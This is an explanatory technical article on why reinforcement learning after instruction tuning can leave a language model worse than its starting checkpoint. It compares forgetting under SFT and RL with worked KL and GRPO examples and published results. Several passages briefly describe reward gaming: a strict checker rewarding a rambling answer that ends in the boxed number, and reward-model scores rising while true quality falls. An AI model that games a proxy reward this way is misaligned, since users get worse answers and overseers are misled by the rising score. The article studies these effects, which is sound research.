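# Why reinforcement learning can leave a language model worse than the checkpoint it started from

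## How RL changes a trained model, and what counts as a regression

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical score and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late, to a model that can already write, answer questions and follow instructions. The score usually goes up, but the model may get worse at something else. After RL on mathematics, for example, it might translate less well or ignore formatting instructions that it used to follow. Such a loss is a regression, a fall in a measured ability below the level of the starting checkpoint (the saved copy of the model from just before RL) under the same test conditions.

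Researchers disagree about why regressions happen and how common they are. One common explanation is distribution mismatch, in which the RL stage uses different material from the earlier model's training and the model drifts away from that earlier version. But the term covers several things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what each stage of training does.

### From predicting text to earning reward

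A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make real text, mostly from the web, more probable. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. For example, it might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" by asking the same about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

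Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually in the form of instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer. Developers collect prompts $x$ with good responses $y$, written by people or by other models, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the response. The sum leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model does not learn to write users' questions. Every response token has the same weight, including those that determine the opening phrase, the order of the steps, the number and the unit after it.

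The RL stage needs prompts but no ready-made responses, because the model writes its own and something scores them. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

One common scorer is a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model so that the difference between its scores predicts the choice:

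$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is about 73%. The score is a proxy for quality, and like any learned estimate it has errors.

The alternative is a verifiable reward, which replaces the second model with a program that checks the response. In Lambert's example, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs unit tests. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

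The order and size of the training stages have changed over the years. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods went into ChatGPT, in three stages: instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model built from 33,000 prompts, and RL on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, then finished with RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 alternated between SFT and RL: SFT on reasoning samples, a long RL run, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and more RL. In a recipe like R1's, "the model before RL" could mean several checkpoints. Some researchers skip SFT and run RL directly on the pre-trained model, which is then the starting checkpoint.

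### What the RL step maximises

The plain aim is to maximise the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of RL prompts. A unit test has no slope for an optimiser to follow, so RL takes an indirect route, the policy gradient. It samples responses from the policy and then raises or lowers the probability of each according to how well it did. As a loss:

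$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The optimiser holds the samples and the advantage $A$ fixed while it computes the gradient. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. The update makes a sampled response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

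Apart from $A$ and the source of $y$, this is the same as the SFT loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, makes the same comparison. Both methods follow the gradient of the log-probability of a response. SFT takes the response from a dataset and always multiplies the gradient by 1, while RL samples the response from the current policy and multiplies the gradient by a number that can be negative.

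GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a way of getting the advantage cheaply. The older algorithm PPO trains an extra network to predict rewards. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With a verifiable reward, $r_i$ is 1 or 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Suppose the policy samples eight responses and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward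 part of the update. Some variants, including the one in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026), don't divide by the standard deviation. With two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are then +0.75 and −0.25.

The full GRPO objective, which training maximises, adds two restraints:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right].$$

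The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides a token's probability under the current parameters by its probability under the parameters that generated the batch. Once the ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the desired direction, the clip removes any incentive to move it further. This limits the size of each step but does little to limit the total change over training, because many small steps can add up to a large change. Lambert also points out that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch. In those runs, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip never acts.

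Total distance is the business of the second restraint, the KL penalty. Without GRPO's machinery, the KL-penalised objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the starting checkpoint, and $\beta$ sets how much reward a unit of movement must earn to be worthwhile.

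### How far the policy has moved

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. It is not symmetric, and the order matters a good deal for this subject. Take a model that answers some question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and suppose RL moves it to 90% and 10%. From the start to the new policy, the divergence is

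$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. From the new policy to the start, it is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}.$$

The gap widens as the new policy gives B less often. When it gives A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%, the first number is 2.09 and the second is 0.50. As the probability of B goes to zero, the first grows without limit, while the second never rises above about 0.51. The first direction weights each answer by how often the *old* model gave it, so an answer that used to appear 40% of the time still counts heavily after it disappears. The second weights each answer by how often the *new* model gives it, so an answer that has disappeared gets almost no weight.

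The KL penalty in RL uses the second direction, with the trained policy first. This is convenient because the trainer already has samples from the policy and only has to compute their probabilities under the reference. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as $u - \ln u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token. In the example, A gives 0.072 and B gives 1.614. Averaged over the new policy's own choices, nine A's to one B, the result is 0.23 again. But the penalty for dropping an answer that the old model gave four times in ten is only modest and bounded.

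How much movement a given $\beta$ allows follows from a known solution. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, written $\pi_\star$, multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$ If A earns reward 1 and B earns 0, then a $\beta$ of about 0.56 takes the 60/40 model to precisely 90/10. At a $\beta$ of 0.1 the optimum leaves B roughly one chance in 33,000. Training may stop well short of the optimum, but the formula shows that a penalty can be present and still permit a very large change.

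SFT and RL also minimise the divergence in different directions, as Lambert derives in *Lecture 10* of a companion course. Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the divergence from the data to the model, so the model must give some probability to everything in the data. Maximising the KL-penalised RL objective is the same as minimising the divergence from the model to $\pi_\star$, which a model can do reasonably well while covering only part of what $\pi_\star$ covers. The second equivalence holds only with the KL penalty. Many recipes for reasoning models set $\beta$ to zero, and the training recipes of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large open models of 2026, have no KL penalty toward a reference model.

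All of these figures are for a single prompt. A KL value for a whole model is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are chosen. Suppose the A/B question is typical of the mathematics prompts in an RL run, and the same run has shifted the policy by 2 nats on translation requests. The measured KL would then be 0.23 on mathematics prompts and 1.1 on an even mixture of the two. Translation can shift even if the run included no translation requests, since the same parameters produce every response. The usual KL penalty would not include that shift, because the trainer computes it on the RL prompts. In *CFA*, a paper on limiting such damage, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that any constraint on outputs requires a reference distribution and a set of inputs on which to compare. A copy of the starting checkpoint can provide the reference distribution, but choosing the inputs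 means guessing where the harm will occur.

Policy drift is the change in the policy's outputs relative to the starting checkpoint. Its value depends on both the direction of comparison and the set of prompts used to measure it.

### What can fail to match

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the RL loop to a starting model, a set of prompts and a reward function. Each corresponds to a mismatch with earlier training, given that the model now generates the responses it is trained on.

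*DeepSeekMath* took the prompts for its RL stage from its own instruction data, using about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and deliberately leaving out the other questions. All of these prompts were already in the training pipeline, so only the mixture changed. That is enough to create a mismatch, because during RL the model no longer practised whatever the omitted questions had been maintaining.

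Much of Tülu 3's instruction data came from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but in its RL stage the model trained on its own responses. For the sum-of-primes problem, an instruction dataset might contain one tidy worked solution. Eight responses sampled from the policy might include a detour, a lucky guess and a page of repetition, and RL reinforces whichever ones end in the correct answer, 77. The sampled responses also change as the policy changes, while a dataset stays fixed. This difference isn't necessarily harmful, because a model already assigns fairly high probability to its own responses, and some researchers consider that a protection.

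Reinforcement learning can reward different features of a response from those that instruction tuning favoured. Suppose a model writes two responses to the same problem. The first lists the eight primes, adds them in order and finishes with "the total is 77", but omits the box in which the checking program looks for the answer. The second rambles and contradicts itself, but ends with 77 in the box. A strict checker gives the first 0 and the second 1, whereas instruction tuning on clear worked solutions would have favoured the first.

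A team that ran RL on exactly its instruction prompts would remove the first mismatch but not the other two. Broadening the range of prompts does not fix a checker that ignores the reasoning.

### Worse than which model?

A regression, as defined above, is a fall below the starting checkpoint's performance. Published complaints about RL often use a different standard with little comment, and the choice of standard can change whether a result counts as a regression.

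One possible baseline is the pre-trained model. Claims about an "alignment tax", the loss of general skills in exchange for better-behaved answers, often use this baseline, as do claims about pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Suppose a pre-trained model scores 70 on some test, its instruction-tuned successor scores 60, and the model after RL scores 64. The final model is worse than the pre-trained one, but instruction tuning caused the loss and RL recovered part of it. If the scores are instead 50, 65 and 60, RL caused a regression even though the final model beats the pre-trained one by 10 points.

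Most current recipes start RL from an instruction-tuned model, so that model is the natural baseline. Comparing the RL-trained model with it isolates the effect of RL, provided that the prompt format, sampling settings and scoring stay the same.

A third and stricter baseline is the model's own best earlier checkpoint. Shen and colleagues define it prompt by prompt. Let $m(q,t)$ be the probability that the model solves prompt $q$ with one sample at checkpoint $t$, and let $m^\star(q,t)$ be the highest value it has reached so far, the start included. Then, averaging over prompts,

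$$\underbrace{\bar m(t) - \bar m(0)}_{\text{net gain}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[m^\star(q,t) - m(q,0)]}_{\text{attained gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[m^\star(q,t) - m(q,t)]}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}.$$

A model's average success rate can rise during training even as it gets worse on some prompts. Suppose its success rate on one prompt climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 and stays there, while its rate on another starts at 0.8, reaches 0.9 midway and ends at 0.5. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. This net gain of 0.2 is an attained gain of 0.4, measured from each prompt's start to its peak, minus an unrecovered loss of 0.2, measured from peak to end. The average hides the fact that the second prompt ended below both its peak and its starting level. If that prompt had ended at 0.85, the model would still have lost some ability, but this would not be a regression in the strict sense because the rate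 would be above where it started. Forgetting, the loss during later training of an ability the model had before, covers both cases.

Averaging across benchmarks hides losses in the same way. Kumar and colleagues express each benchmark's result as a relative change from the model before RL. If one benchmark falls by 50% and five others rise by 10%, the mean change is zero.

The training reward can rise while the model falls below any of these baselines, because it measures only the average score of responses sampled from the current policy on the RL prompts. That average does not cover abilities the prompts do not exercise, so the model can become worse at them than its instruction-tuned or pre-trained predecessor while the reward climbs. Even on the RL prompts, gains on some can outweigh losses on others, leaving the model below its own earlier best on the prompts where it lost ground. If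 the score comes from a reward model, it can also keep rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. A KL penalty limits these regressions but does not rule them out, for the reasons given above about its direction and the choice of prompts.

There are five competing explanations of what happens in practice. The first is that RL stays close to its starting model and forgets little. The second is that RL on unfamiliar data erases the skills that the data leaves out. The third is that the reward causes the damage. The fourth is that RL narrows its own training data as it proceeds. The fifth is that the problem is in the starting checkpoint or the test.

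## The view that RL stays near its starting model and forgets little

The usual alternative to RL for adding a skill to a finished model is another round of SFT. Several groups have trained copies of the same model both ways and found that SFT damages the model's other abilities far more. On this view, RL does less damage because it tends to stay close to the starting checkpoint. Many policies would score well on the new task, and RL tends to reach one that differs little from the original model and so keeps most of its abilities.

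### The same task taught by SFT and by RL

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use (writing the correct call to an external program). For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, on the same prompts. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT responses came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

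They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. One run of each would have shown little, because a low learning rate (the size of each parameter update) usually reduces both. With RL, the old benchmark scores stayed almost flat as accuracy on the new task rose, while with SFT they fell. SFT did worst on mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses. On chemistry and tool use, it kept some of the old abilities at first but lost them quickly as it approached its highest accuracy. SFT on 7B and 14B versions of the model gave the same trade-off on chemistry, from a higher starting point.

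A benchmark score can fall for a shallow reason, such as wrongly formatted answers. To look for deeper changes, Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and compared which paragraphs each model represented internally as similar. The RL model scored 0.94 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the starting checkpoint. An SFT model with about the same accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

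Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each on one of three target tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two, on the MATH benchmark and on two safety datasets. Writing $\mathcal{A}(\pi,\mathcal{T})$ for the accuracy of policy $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, with $\pi_0$ the starting checkpoint and $\pi_T$ the trained model, they defined

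$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{A}(\pi_T,\mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_T,\mathcal{T}'_j)\big],$$

where the $\mathcal{T}'_j$ are the $M$ other tasks. The table gives gain and drop in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative drop means that the other tasks improved on average. REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm, without GRPO's comparison within a group.

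| Model and method | IFEval: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
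| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These results compare RL with the starting checkpoint as well as with SFT, and the starting checkpoint is the baseline that matters for a regression. In five of the six GRPO runs, the average score on the other tasks hardly changed from that baseline, though an average could hide a loss on safety behind a gain on MATH. RL also preserved open-ended conversational ability. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, Llama 8B's win rate was 41.6% before training. After training on Countdown, it was 42.0% with RL and 0.0% with SFT.

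The pattern holds for models trained on one task after another. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven question-answering datasets in turn. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its peak on each dataset by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU not used in training, SFT cut the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

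This comparison is less reliable than the other two because the SFT learning rate was ten times the RL one and each result comes from a single run. GRPO also learned one of the later datasets, a set of pathology questions, much less well than SFT, ending at 41.3% against 62.2%. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from learning less, which would have changed the model less.

Models that other developers had already trained give some independent support for this view. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method meant to repair lost instruction following. It looked for suitable cases among models made by further RL on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, but reports that their losses on IFEval were negligible, so there was nothing worth repairing.

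### A proposed law of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues went on to look for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. Their candidate is the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint to the trained model, averaged over prompts $x$ from the *new* task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

This direction weights each response by how often the old model gave it. The law is attractive because nobody can list everything a language model could do before RL, but developers already have the prompts for the new task. If the law holds, they can use those prompts to estimate how much the model has forgotten without testing its old abilities.

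Hundreds of full RL runs on language models would have cost too much, so they used a small-scale task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit label, which counts as correct if it is even for an even digit or odd for an odd one. Several different outputs can therefore be correct, as with essays or proofs. They pre-trained the network on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The RL reward accepted any label of the right parity.

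Over about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL, whichever method produced the model. On the toy task, a quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, accounting for 96% of the variation. For the language models the figure was 0.71, and Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship in their own runs. On the toy task, measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58, as did changes in internal activations, at 0.52 and 0.55. KL in the other direction reached 0.93, so the toy task gives little reason to insist on one direction.

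KL and forgetting could fit together well only because both grow during training. The "oracle" experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the KL deliberately. If distance from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should forget very little when its labels come from the correct distribution closest to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated that distribution for every digit image and ran ordinary SFT on labels sampled from it. The network kept more of its ability to classify clothing than it did under RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one. On this evidence, RL does not itself protect old knowledge, and any method that reaches the same distribution does equally well. However, both tests used the toy task, and the researchers say they do not know why a large shift on the new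 task should disrupt old knowledge.

### Why a model's own samples lead to nearby solutions

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to test whether RL forgets less because it trains on the model's own responses or because it learns from wrong responses as well as right ones. GRPO has both features. A variant they call 1–0 REINFORCE gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the model trains on its own responses but never on its errors. SFT has neither feature. SimPO, a method that makes a good response more probable relative to a bad one, used right and wrong responses from outside sources. The 1–0 variant behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, so training on the model's own responses reduced forgetting, while learning from errors made little difference.

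For example, suppose a model solves a geometry problem correctly with algebra 30% of the time, with a diagram 10% of the time, and with vectors 0.1% of the time. The rest of its answers are wrong. RL samples some responses and rewards the correct ones. Among these, algebra outnumbers diagrams by three to one because the model already used it three times as often. If the model learned to reproduce exactly the rewarded responses, it would use algebra about 75% of the time and diagrams about 25%, with vectors still very rare.

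No other policy that always answers correctly is as close to the starting checkpoint. Taking the new policy first, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\ln \pi_0(\text{correct}) = -\ln 0.401 \approx 0.91 \text{ nats},$$

where $q$ is the starting policy with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. A policy that always drew a diagram would be at 2.30 nats, and one that always used vectors at 6.91. All three get full marks. SFT goes wherever its dataset points, so if the worked solutions all happen to use vectors, SFT pulls the model towards the most distant of the three.

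RL repeats this step many times, each time starting from the previous step's policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, the process converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence from the start. The proof assumes that each step fits the rewarded responses exactly or almost exactly, and that the policies belong to a mathematically convenient family, which is generally not true of neural networks. A real gradient step also departs from the ideal because algebra appears in more of the samples than diagrams do, so its probability rises faster and its lead can grow. The theorem also minimises KL with the new policy as the first argument, while the proposed law has the old policy first. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect a bias towards nearby solutions, but it does not guarantee that a language model will find the nearest one.

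Two other theoretical papers reach similar conclusions through different arguments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that RL strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, whereas SFT keeps only those in the demonstrations. The damage from SFT should therefore depend on who wrote the demonstrations. Demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, presumably because the smaller Qwen3 model already solved problems in a more similar way. After SFT, that Qwen3 model even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so SFT is not always the worse choice. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a very simple classifier that SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct, because the model also fits the demonstrations' style,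 which can disturb what it had learned about content.

### When seeking one mode protects the others

One standard argument is that RL should forget more than SFT. SFT minimises forward KL, so it must cover everything in its data. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, so it can ignore parts of its target and seems more likely to lose old skills.

Chen and colleagues tested this argument with bell curves on a line. The ideal policy has a large hump, or mode, on the left for old knowledge and a smaller one on the right for the new task. They measured how much the model's curve overlapped each hump, and stopped training when the overlap with the new-task hump had risen by 0.9.

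The standard argument held when the model was a single bell curve over the old hump. Training with forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with that hump, and training with reverse KL lost 0.70. A single curve has to move away from the old position to cover the new one, but forward KL stretches it across both.

They then gave the model two curves, a large one near the old hump and a small one partway to the new hump. Reverse KL moved the small curve to the new hump and left the old hump largely intact. Forward KL now lost 0.12. All its training samples came from the new hump, so the model first stretched the small curve and then took probability from the large one to cover the new data.

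Chen and colleagues consider a curve with two modes "arguably" closer to a language model, which can already do many different things. That seems reasonable, but a one-dimensional curve with five adjustable numbers can only illustrate the idea. Even in the simulation, reverse KL began to lose the old hump too when they moved the new hump further from the small curve.

### How much on-policy data SFT needs

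If training on its own responses protects a model from forgetting, SFT on those responses should protect it too. The way to try this with the least compute is to sample responses from the starting checkpoint once, keep the correct ones and run SFT on them. Chen and colleagues call this Self-SFT, and it did not work well. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 34.6 points on the other tasks, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0. With GRPO, they lost 0.3 and 0.5 points.

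This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, under which self-SFT should have come close to the oracle. The starting checkpoint's correct responses are samples from the distribution $q$ in the geometry example, the nearest policy that is always right. One likely reason self-SFT fell short is that the dataset held at most five responses to each prompt, out of an enormous number of possible ones. Two passes over so few examples can teach a model those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. ParityMNIST has only ten possible outputs, so the problem hardly arises there.

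SFT forgot much less when its data was refreshed during training. In Iterative-SFT, the model generates new responses at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts) and trains on the correct ones. On both Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as targets, this roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from an RL run, which came from successive versions of the policy, forgot only slightly more than RL itself. So SFT does not need a fresh sample for every update to limit forgetting. In these experiments, generating new responses once per epoch was enough, though generating them only at the start of training was not.

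### The dispute over the cause

Lai and colleagues agree that RL forgets less, and all three groups agree that the KL penalty is not the main reason but disagree about what is. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues' explanation as learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues describe it as the effect of a particular way of estimating the advantage. Neither description matches Lai and colleagues' own wording very well.

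An early version of their paper attributes RL's low forgetting to "implicit regularization from reward-variance-weighted updates". Its theorem says that the expected interference of an RL update with old tasks equals that of an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the reward, plus an error term. For a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It never exceeds 0.25, and it is about 0.02 for a question the model answers correctly 2% of the time. But the theorem defines the advantage as the reward minus a baseline. GRPO, which performed best in their main experiments, also divides by the standard deviation, so the variance of the advantage is 1 whenever the rewards in a group differ.

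In the June 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues make a simpler claim, that RL "naturally focuses gradient updates on samples where the model can produce meaningful responses". If the model solves a question 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight responses will contain no success, and those groups give GRPO no reward signal. SFT trains at full strength on the reference answer to such a question, however unlikely the model is to produce it. They present this as a more detailed explanation of why on-policy data helps, so the two sides now agree more than their descriptions of each other suggest.

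The earlier experiments do not settle the rest of the dispute. The 1–0 REINFORCE result is evidence against negative examples as the reason RL forgets little. The REINFORCE results in the table are evidence against GRPO's advantage estimate as the reason, although REINFORCE lost more than GRPO when Llama trained on IFEval. But these methods also learn nothing from questions that the model never solves, so they are selective in the way that Lai and colleagues have in mind.

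Self-SFT is more informative because it too trains only on questions that the starting checkpoint can solve, yet it caused a great deal of forgetting. Lai and colleagues' own filtering experiment points the same way. They removed in advance the questions on which the model had no success, which cut the training data by about half. If those questions were harmless because RL doesn't learn from them, forgetting should have stayed about the same. Instead, it rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, though again in single runs. Selective updates may well help, but they don't seem to be sufficient.

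Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* Because SFT and RL differ in many ways, they tried to vary only who writes the responses. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, and had the teacher write the text in some runs and the student in others. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters as the student, the best average accuracy on the target tasks was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's. The source of the text also made little difference to average scores on seven other benchmarks, which changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5\times10^{-5}$.

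Learning rate clearly explains much of the forgetting in SFT as well. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that settings within three points of the best new-task score can differ sharply in how much the model forgets. On science and tool use, some of these settings lower scores on earlier abilities by more than 12 points. A researcher who tunes SFT only for the new task could easily pick one of them and then attribute the forgetting to SFT itself.

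Even so, learning rate doesn't explain the whole gap. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each method's best trade-offs over similar ranges of learning rates. Self-SFT forgot less when Chen and colleagues lowered its learning rate, but it no longer reached the same accuracy, even with more epochs.

The two sets of results can be reconciled because distillation and RL train the model towards different targets. In distillation, the student moves towards the teacher regardless of which one writes the text. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes this argument formally for a method in which the teacher is the model itself with extra information in its prompt. Sampling from the student determines which texts receive feedback, but the teacher still sets the target, which need not be the nearest good policy. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the target consists of the model's own successful responses. The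 protection against forgetting would then come from combining on-policy sampling with a reward that only selects among the samples, since on-policy sampling alone would not be enough.

### Where on-policy RL was not enough

The combination also failed in a robotics study. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's movements. They trained it on a series of manipulation tasks, without any protection for the earlier ones. Its success rate on tasks it had already learned fell by 0.3 points, and it improved on tasks it had never trained on.

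They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries. They then changed one part of the setup at a time. Forgetting rose to 78.7 points when SFT replaced RL. It was 11.4 points with RL on a network of only 12 million parameters, and 40.9 points with RL on the large model without LoRA. In all three cases, success on the untrained tasks fell from above 50% to about zero.

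Hu and colleagues explain the effect of size geometrically. A large network has so many parameters that an update for a new task mostly points in directions that old tasks do not depend on. Their measure of the overlap between new and old tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

The LoRA result is harder to interpret. Forgetting was still only 0.6 points when the rank was raised from 32 to 512, so low rank in itself probably doesn't explain why LoRA forgot so little. Full training changed the weights roughly ten times as much as LoRA did, by one measure of total size. It also lowered success on the training tasks by about 50 points, to 7.3%, which looks more like a failed training run than ordinary forgetting. Lai and colleagues updated every parameter of a model of similar size at a low learning rate without such a collapse, so the size of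 the updates may matter more than their rank.

### What the view predicts

The geometry example also shows when regressions should be small. The shortest distance from the starting checkpoint to a policy that is always right is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the checkpoint's success rate on the prompt. This distance is 0.92 nats if the model already succeeds 40% of the time, 4.6 at 1%, and 9.2 at 0.01%. RL should therefore do little harm when it sharpens something the model can already do in several ways, and more when good responses are rare at the start. For regressions to stay small, the samples also have to come from a recent version of the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study RL on older samples, although they note that such methods are popular.

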